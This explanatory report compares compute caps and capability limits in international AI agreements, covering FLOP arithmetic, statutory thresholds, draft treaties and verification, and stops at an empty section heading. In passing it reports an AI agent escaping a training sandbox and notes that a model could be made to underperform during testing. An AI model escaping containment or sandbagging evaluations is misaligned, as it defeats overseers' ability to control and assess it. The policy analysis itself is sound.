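# Capability Limits and Compute Limits in International AI Agreements

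## What an AI agreement can limit

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states to restrict how they and the companies under their jurisdiction build or use AI. No agreement now in force limits the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, though several governments would like one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU was renewing its push for a global pact, hoping that the US midterm elections had weakened a president who resisted the idea.

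An international AI agreement can limit compute or capabilities. A compute limit caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or the speed or number of the chips that perform them. A capability limit prohibits or restricts models that can do specified things, such as explain clearly how to make a lethal pathogen. The choice of what to limit determines most of the other drafting decisions, because it settles what inspectors count or test and what a cheating party would try to hide.

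### From chips to harm

AI models run on specialised chips that do simple arithmetic very fast. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of such steps it does per second, written FLOP/s, and a model's training compute is the total number of steps that went into training it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with the Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, which has 604,800 seconds, one A100 performs

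312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

At that rated speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in two American state laws.

An agreement can cap the number of chips and their combined speed, or it can cap the operations in any one training run. These limits differ because a modest cluster will exceed any cap on operations if it runs for long enough, and an enormous one can stay under the cap if it is used for other work. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, on computing clusters above a certain speed.

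In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of France is", the training process adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that "Paris" becomes more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p over all the words in that text (strictly, fragments of words), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model scores 0.69 on a word to which it gave a probability of one half and 4.6 on a word to which it gave one in a hundred, so a lower loss means better prediction. An agreement could therefore prohibit models whose loss on an agreed text falls below an agreed value. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist,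 proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss to inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures and listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models because it lets developers train a larger model, with more parameters for storing patterns, on more data. Researchers have found that loss, a measure of prediction error, falls smoothly and predictably as model size and data grow, a relationship called a scaling law. Lower loss usually brings greater ability, because models learn easy patterns such as spelling, grammar and common phrases early, and improving further requires harder skills. For example, being able to do a calculation helps a model predict its last line. Developers responded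 to these results by using more compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

The step from loss to capability is much less smooth than the step from compute to loss. The same article reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests use all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying ability improves steadily. They may be right, but this should reassure treaty drafters only a little, because many of the harms in question are also all-or-nothing, as when a recipe for a pathogen either works or doesn't.

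Post-training, which shapes what a pretrained model can do, weakens the connection further. For example, developers may give the model thousands of math problems and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that such enhancements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning, one of the main methods, usually used about 1% of the pretraining compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a more recent example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a limit on loss would have treated them alike. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, largely thanks to reinforcement learning.

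An agreement can also limit inference compute, the operations used to run a model after training, which a cap on training compute does not cover. A model that writes several pages of reasoning before answering uses far more inference compute than one that answers at once, and often answers better. One reply uses very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

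A model's capability is what it can do after all these stages, and a capability evaluation is a structured test of that. A simple example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators might have a model troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and have biologists grade its advice. A capability limit is a rule based on the results of such tests.

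Finally, an agreement could limit the risk of harm directly. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of the options by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk thresholds, which set a maximum probability for a given amount of damage. Aviation regulators set such a limit on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of accident data and failure modes that engineers understand well. AI has neither, and the Forum considers risk thresholds hard to implement for now. Drafters therefore have to choose between chips, which are easy to count but only indirectly related to harm, and quantities more closely related to harm, which are progressively harder to measure. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder proxy for its risks.

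### Triggers and prohibitions

Every current statute that sets a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, uses it as a trigger. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties such as reporting or testing, but may carry on. Setting a trigger is easier than drafting a treaty prohibition, which makes crossing the threshold itself a violation.

| Law | Threshold | Operations that count | What crossing it brings |
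|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | All computation used for training, cumulatively | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
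| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Much the same duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident. Developers above $500 million must also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs |

The European figure comes from the July 2026 consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, and the Californian one from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the act closely tracks California's law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. None of the three laws uses its compute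 figure to ban anything. The EU AI Act does prohibit some practices, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows those prohibitions in a separate chapter from the rules on general-purpose models.

These triggers are wrong, but errors in a trigger are tolerable. The EU's threshold covers too many models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would pass within months. The article also noted that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. For the developer of a harmless model, the error means paperwork and some testing.

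The American figure, by contrast, seems too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). If counting under the statutes' own rules gives the same result, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under California or New York law. That is embarrassing, but a legislature can fix it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the EU Act lets the Commission designate a model below its compute figure.

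If a treaty uses the same number as the threshold for a ban, both errors become serious. A ban that covers too much stops harmless and valuable projects, and states will resist it or leave the treaty. One that covers too little would have permitted the models McCandlish described, even with every party in full compliance. Developers would also have a strong incentive to design models that fall just under the threshold, which hardly matters when crossing it only requires a report. A treaty can also be slower to correct, since a change may need the consent of governments that benefit from the mistake.

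The academic case for compute thresholds does not support bans either. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends them as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs, though they accept precautionary measures that regulators can lift later. The researchers who have published draft treaties with compute caps since 2023 therefore also need to explain why a crude measure is a good enough basis for a ban.

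### Checking a rival

Domestic regulators can mostly take a company's word for how much compute it used because they have legal powers to enforce the rules. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But in November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

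Rival states cannot fall back on the courts, because no court can compel a foreign government to open its data centres. That government may also be the developer, or be quietly helping one. The two American statutes are no guide here, because they exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and a treaty would have to bind that government.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes what verification would require when parties cannot rely on trust. Verification means that one party can attest to what another has done, and for AI it has to work without exposing the model or the developer's secrets. Between geopolitical rivals, the measuring hardware and software must detect tampering and respond to it. Several countries must audit these components together, so that each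 is confident the others have not hidden a backdoor. Supply chains also need guarding, or chips will go missing before they reach a monitored building. Developers may also rent computing capacity in a country outside the scheme.

Verification conflicts with secrecy, because a state that proves how much computing power it has, and where, also tells its rival what to target. According to the brief, parties could verify the amount, location and allocation of compute now or in the near future, but methods for examining the inner workings of a model are not yet reliable enough to convince other parties. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, partly solves the secrecy problem for capability tests. It lets an evaluator run a test on a model without seeing the model, and without the developer seeing the test. The Board doubts that it would hold against every state-level attacker. Expert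 estimates for building verification into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

### Four tests for a limit

A compute limit and a capability limit can each look sensible on paper and fail in use. Four tests bring out the differences.

Measurability concerns whether, and how early, two parties who distrust each other would reach the same verdict on the same model. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins and an outsider can check it afterwards, although no agreed standard for counting it existed when Heim and Koessler wrote. A capability evaluation needs a model to test, so a developer may already have built a model the treaty forbids before anyone can evaluate it.

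The second test is whether a limit still holds as algorithms improve and developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, after three years a developer could stay under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP and still train a model that would have needed 16 times as much compute when the cap was set. A capability limit does not loosen in this way, because it forbids the same capabilities regardless of how much compute they require.

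A limit resists gaming if it is hard for a party to pass the check while defeating its purpose. Under a compute limit, a party might hide chips or shift its effort into stages of training that the rule does not count. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly robust to gaming because a developer who trains with less of it generally gets a weaker model. However, they say this holds for a given architecture and training algorithm, and a determined state would be working to improve both. Under a capability limit, a party can make its model underperform during testing.

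The remaining test is whether expertise is available, meaning that enough people know how to do the checking and both sides would accept them. Checks on compute limits can be based on existing practice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board compares the companies that rent out computing power to airlines, which must verify passenger lists, and to banks, which must verify their customers' identities. Checking capability limits requires people who can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens or cyberattacks would work. Those people are scarcer and often hold secrets themselves.

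## Draft agreements and the reasons for their choice of limit

Public appeals for an AI treaty usually ask governments to forbid a capability, but full draft treaties mostly cap compute. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to show what such a ban could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. The treaty's first article forbids superintelligence, but the limits that inspectors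 would check are mostly on FLOP and chips.

### The drafts and their numbers

The MIRI draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report it beforehand, give officials supervised access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission.

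A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which in this draft includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the parameters of many of them. Published models cannot be recalled, so the draft lets people keep using them and is meant only to prevent large improvements to them.

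These thresholds fit together with a rule about hardware. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must keep it in a declared, monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and serves as a unit for comparing chips of different types.) Scher and colleagues assume that a chip in real use runs at about half its rated speed, which for an H100 doing low-precision arithmetic is roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Sixteen of them then do 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and reach the reporting threshold in

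10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about two years. A violator with the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could therefore train a model that should have been reported, but could train a banned one only very slowly.

Other drafters chose higher limits than MIRI did. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, three of which are comparable to MIRI's. Al Ramiah and colleagues set their cap at 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues chose 10^27, as did Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The two 10^27 proposals also limit FLOP/s, which restricts how fast anyone can train or run a model.

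The strictest and loosest of these caps differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop frontier development at once. It was slightly below the frontier in 2025, when DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had already used about 3 × 10^24. A cap of 10^27 would have permitted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, since by McCandlish's account they used less than 10^26. It would restrain only future models, and only for as long as developers need more compute than that to build them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 6.3). For this reason, their draft also restricts research on better training methods.

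For capability limits, there are statements of principle but no comparable treaty text. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. These covered self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of the others. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on their own list. The most recent proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30, 2026 essay by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company.

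| Text | Threshold | Central demand | Who or what does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22; post-training cap of 10^23 | States agree to "ban and prohibit AI training above the following thresholds" | US and Chinese inspectors, with an international technical body |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | A cap on training compute | On-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, challenge inspections |
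| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP, plus a limit on FLOP/s | A cap on training compute and on speed | On-site inspectors, developer licences, approval before training |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP, plus a limit on FLOP/s | A cap on training compute and on speed | Developer licences, approval before training, cryptographic proof of what was trained |
| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | No number | No AI should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" (one of five red lines) | National regulators |
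| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | No number | Governments should agree on red lines "by the end of 2026" | Unspecified |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No number | "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" | Unspecified |

OpenAI's essay adds a second principle, that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which is closely related to pretraining loss, as a shared measure. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of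 saying there are no limits.

The second principle in Altman and Brockman's essay puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that the safeguards are good enough before going further. Under current American law, a developer that crosses a threshold mainly has to publish and report. But nobody could violate the proposal as it stands, because the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and the essay doesn't say who decides when either has happened. Altman and Brockman also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That depends partly on the monitors, so the same model might be acceptable in a company with good oversight and forbidden in one without it. A treaty could include a rule like that, but it would have to specify the oversight as carefully as the model.

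### The argument from timing

Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". They chose compute instead because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do. Inspectors can refuse a training run before it starts because of its planned compute, but they can test for a capability only once a model has it.

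Being late matters because a finished model is hard to get rid of. Suppose a developer trains a model, tests it and finds that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The model is now illegal under a capability limit, but it is a file that can be copied. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive, and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. The developer's government may want to keep a copy. From then on, as Scher and colleagues point out, the treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more invasive inspection. A model that is good at AI research creates a further problem because it can help its owners find training methods that need less compute.

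Some harm could also occur before the test. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. A rule that applied only at release would have applied too late to prevent that incident.

Arms control offers precedents for both approaches, which also differ in how early they apply. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships. Explosive yield and displacement are proxies for military power, much as FLOP is for capability, but they gave the parties less to argue about. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons instead defines the weapons it covers by function, as lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It bars states from using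 or transferring such weapons, but Scher and colleagues note that its wording would not stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident. That is tolerable for a laser, which does no harm until someone fires it, but they think superintelligence has to be stopped at an earlier stage.

One reply is that testing can begin before training ends. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Inspectors could test these and halt the run when a forbidden capability begins to appear. The MIRI draft already provides for this in runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where the technical body can demand checkpoints and pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if it sees worrying capabilities.

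Testing checkpoints during training only partly answers the argument from timing. In a 100-day run at constant speed, the model that inspectors test on day 50 has had half of its final training compute. If the tests take two weeks and training continues meanwhile, the model will have had two more weeks of training by the time the results arrive. The developer could pause training during the tests, but that leaves very expensive chips idle. Post-training can also add a lot of ability, as it did with o3, so inspectors would have to post-train each checkpoint to learn what it could become, which takes time and skill. They would also need to stop the run short of the forbidden capability, and they would have to predict how far short.

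Before inspectors can test checkpoints, they must know that a training run is happening. They would learn this by tracking chips or by requiring developers to report large runs in advance, and both methods depend on measuring compute. A capability limit that works during training therefore also needs a compute threshold to trigger inspections, at least between states that don't trust each other.

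The other reply is that developers can forecast a large model's abilities from small ones. They already do this with some success. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. But on another test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

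Treaty drafters would be forecasting capabilities harder to predict than the pass rate on programming problems. OpenAI could extrapolate that rate because its small models already solved some of the problems. When every small model scores zero, as the smaller versions of GPT-3 nearly did on arithmetic, there is no trend to extrapolate. Many of the capabilities a treaty would forbid are likely to follow this pattern because they are also all-or-nothing. The person best placed to make the forecast works for the developer who wants to go ahead, so a rival government has little reason to accept it.

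The argument from timing still holds, but it is weaker than it first seems, because a compute cap also rests on a forecast. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and they describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses. With a cap, negotiators make the forecast once, in advance, for every model and with a margin for error, instead of arguing about each model while its developer waits. A wider margin makes the cap safer, but the cap then bans more models that would have done no harm.

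### The argument from purpose

The case for a capability limit is that governments want the treaty to prevent certain harms, and large amounts of computation are not harmful in themselves. A compute limit bans harmless large models, such as a very big weather model, and permits small ones that may be dangerous.

The MIRI draft treaty lets its technical body authorise exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the body's director considers safe. With these exceptions the cap blocks fewer useful systems, but somebody has to judge in advance that a model will be safe, which the cap was meant to avoid. The United States and China can each veto an exception, so either could block the other's medical projects for commercial reasons or because it suspects they are a cover for something else.

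The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could safely test. It presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would be absurd if applied to the developer of an unauthorised weather model. But it is very useful to inspectors, because they need to establish only how many operations a developer used, not what the model might do.

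The more serious half of the objection is that small models can be dangerous. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, than for other models. Its drafters evidently thought that a biology model could be dangerous at a size where a chatbot was not. General models also improve without more compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that even a cap below what developers commonly use will not pause AI progress, because better data and algorithms will keep improving the models under it.

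How well a compute cap works depends on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI's draft agreement is mainly meant to prevent people from losing control of an AI that is better than they are at everything. The most general abilities have so far come from the largest training runs, so a compute cap applies to roughly the right models. A government that mainly fears engineered pandemics or cyberattacks would get much less from the same cap, because a smaller specialised model may have the specific skills it is worried about. The Beijing red lines cover both kinds of danger, so no single FLOP figure could serve as a proxy for all of them.

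Parties to a compute treaty also have to judge safety when they want to relax it. The MIRI draft is meant to last, possibly for decades, until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. It suggests signs to look for, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Finke reviewed eight comparable treaties or pairs of treaties and found that none specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Finke recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap, and ranks the accuracy of those conditions, meaning how well they track the danger, above ease of verification. The MIRI draft does roughly the opposite for the cap itself, putting ease of verification first. Both choices are reasonable, because parties may cheat from the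 first day if the cap cannot be verified, and the years of restraint will have achieved very little if the cap is relaxed on a condition that is easy to verify but has little to do with safety.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risk but have not agreed on any limit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi finished their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. They did set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Both governments scheduled the next exchange for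 no later than November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

An incident channel, such as a hotline, helps governments after something has gone wrong, but it commits neither of them to build less. It may still be a start, since it is a modest confidence-building measure. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose reaching the treaty in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures.

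Britain has the more ambitious plan. On November 30, the day OpenAI published its essay, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would pursue when it takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
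- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement contains no compute figure and no list of forbidden capabilities. The first guardrail comes closest to a limit, and it resembles OpenAI's suggestion that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor their models. A negotiator could turn the guardrail into a capability limit by defining what a model must be unable to hide or resist. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. These may show whether Britain intends a limit that specific.

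None of these initiatives commits a government to a compute limit or a capability limit. Two international statements are partial precedents for capability limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU declared that they would work on defining thresholds for severe AI risks, such as models that help people make biological or chemical weapons or that evade human oversight, but they did not forbid anyone to cross those thresholds. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which restricts one use of AI but leaves states free to build any model. The EU, California and New York have put compute thresholds into law, but only to trigger legal requirements, not to limit compute. The Global Call asks governments to reach an agreement on red lines by December 31, 2026, but they have yet to agree on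 what the red lines are.

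## Defining and counting training compute

The draft treaties state their caps as numbers, such as 10^24 FLOP, but no meter shows how many operations went into a model, so someone has to estimate the total. Two governments that distrust each other will each prefer the assumptions that suit them. The treaty therefore has to specify how to calculate the total and which computation to count. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, examines both questions. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) gives the Commission's own answers. Both documents were written for thresholds that trigger regulatory obligations, and some of their rules would fail in a treaty that bans training above a threshold.

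### Two ways to do the sum

The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for training language models.

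The parameter method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others in a text. This work grows with the text's length, but leaving it out rarely changes the total much. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

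Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators, because chip counts and hours reveal less than a model's design and dataset size, which developers guard closely. This advantage is even greater between rival states. The parameter method's strength is that it can assign operations to particular stages of training.

### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published enough in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* to try both methods on a real model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of them, 37 billion, for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives

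6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, or 18 times as much. That would put the model far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 instead of well below it. A treaty that uses this formula therefore has to specify that only active parameters count.

For the hardware method, DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pretraining on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. If the H800 has the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, then at full speed the chips would have done

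2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The chips must have run at about 35% of peak to match the total from the parameter method. That is normal, so the two counts are consistent. But an inspector who knew only the chips and the hours, and had to allow for any utilisation from 20% to 60%, could only place the total between 1.9 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, widens the range further because halving it roughly doubles the chip's speed. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic. At the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the estimate would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP with 50% utilisation and 1.1 × 10^25 with 60%, so honest estimates could fall on either side of the EU's threshold.

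The two methods are also less independent than they look. Erben and colleagues measure utilisation by comparing the tokens a cluster processes per second with the most it could process, given the model's design. This calculation requires the model's size, so a developer who lies about the size distorts both counts. An independent check needs readings from the chips. These will be somewhat higher than the Commission's total, which excludes repeated work, because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and then calculate them again.

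### Sixteen chips for a week

When Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach their reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. The same chips give very different totals under other assumptions:

| Arithmetic | Utilisation | FLOP in one week | Days to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 60% | 1.1 × 10^22 | 6 |
| 8-bit | 50% | 9.6 × 10^21 | 7 |
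| 16-bit | 100% | 9.6 × 10^21 | 7 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 3.8 × 10^21 | 18 |
| 16-bit | 20% | 1.9 × 10^21 | 37 |

An owner who wants to avoid reporting can claim the figure in the bottom row, and a suspicious rival can allege the one in the top row. Their figures would differ by a factor of six even though they agree on the number of chips and hours.

The treaty can define how to count operations of different precisions. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The MIRI draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If it counted only 16-bit equivalents, each 8-bit operation would presumably count as half, and a developer could do twice as much training under the same cap by switching to 8-bit. The MIRI rule prevents that, but it probably also counts each 32-bit operation as two. A 32-bit run of 6 × 10^23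 operations would then exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24, but would fall under the same cap if operations were counted the Commission's way. The Commission's rule seems better here, since Erben and colleagues report that 32-bit training gives only marginally better models for the same number of operations.

Very low precision is harder to deal with. Some experimental models store parameters in about one bit, so that additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall as low as 0.16, because each operation uses about 38 times less energy. But an addition is still an operation, however little energy it uses. A treaty that adopted their figure would let a developer train a model 38 times as large on the same data without using more of its allowance. Counting only "floating-point" operations leaves a similar gap, because chips can also do arithmetic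 on whole numbers. California's law avoids this by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

Utilisation differs between training runs, so a definition cannot specify it in advance. The treaty could instead presume a high figure, such as 60%, unless the developer produces records that prove a lower one. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, which has the records.

### When the two counts disagree

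Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The study's annex instead says harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation.

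This is reasonable for a reporting duty but much too lenient for a ban. Suppose a run used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the MIRI cap. The developer reports the chips honestly but understates the training data, so the parameter method gives 4 × 10^23. The geometric mean is 8.9 × 10^23, which is below the cap, and the fivefold gap is too small to trigger an alarm. Using the higher estimate would prevent this. So would setting the alarm to trigger at a smaller gap, which is feasible because research cited by Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two.

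The European Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. If a ban caps training runs at 10^24 and requires a run to be legal even when actual compute is 30% above the estimate, a developer can report no more than 7.7 × 10^23. If the ban makes no allowance for this error, a developer could use up to 1.3 × 10^24 and still report an estimate within the cap.

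### What belongs in the total

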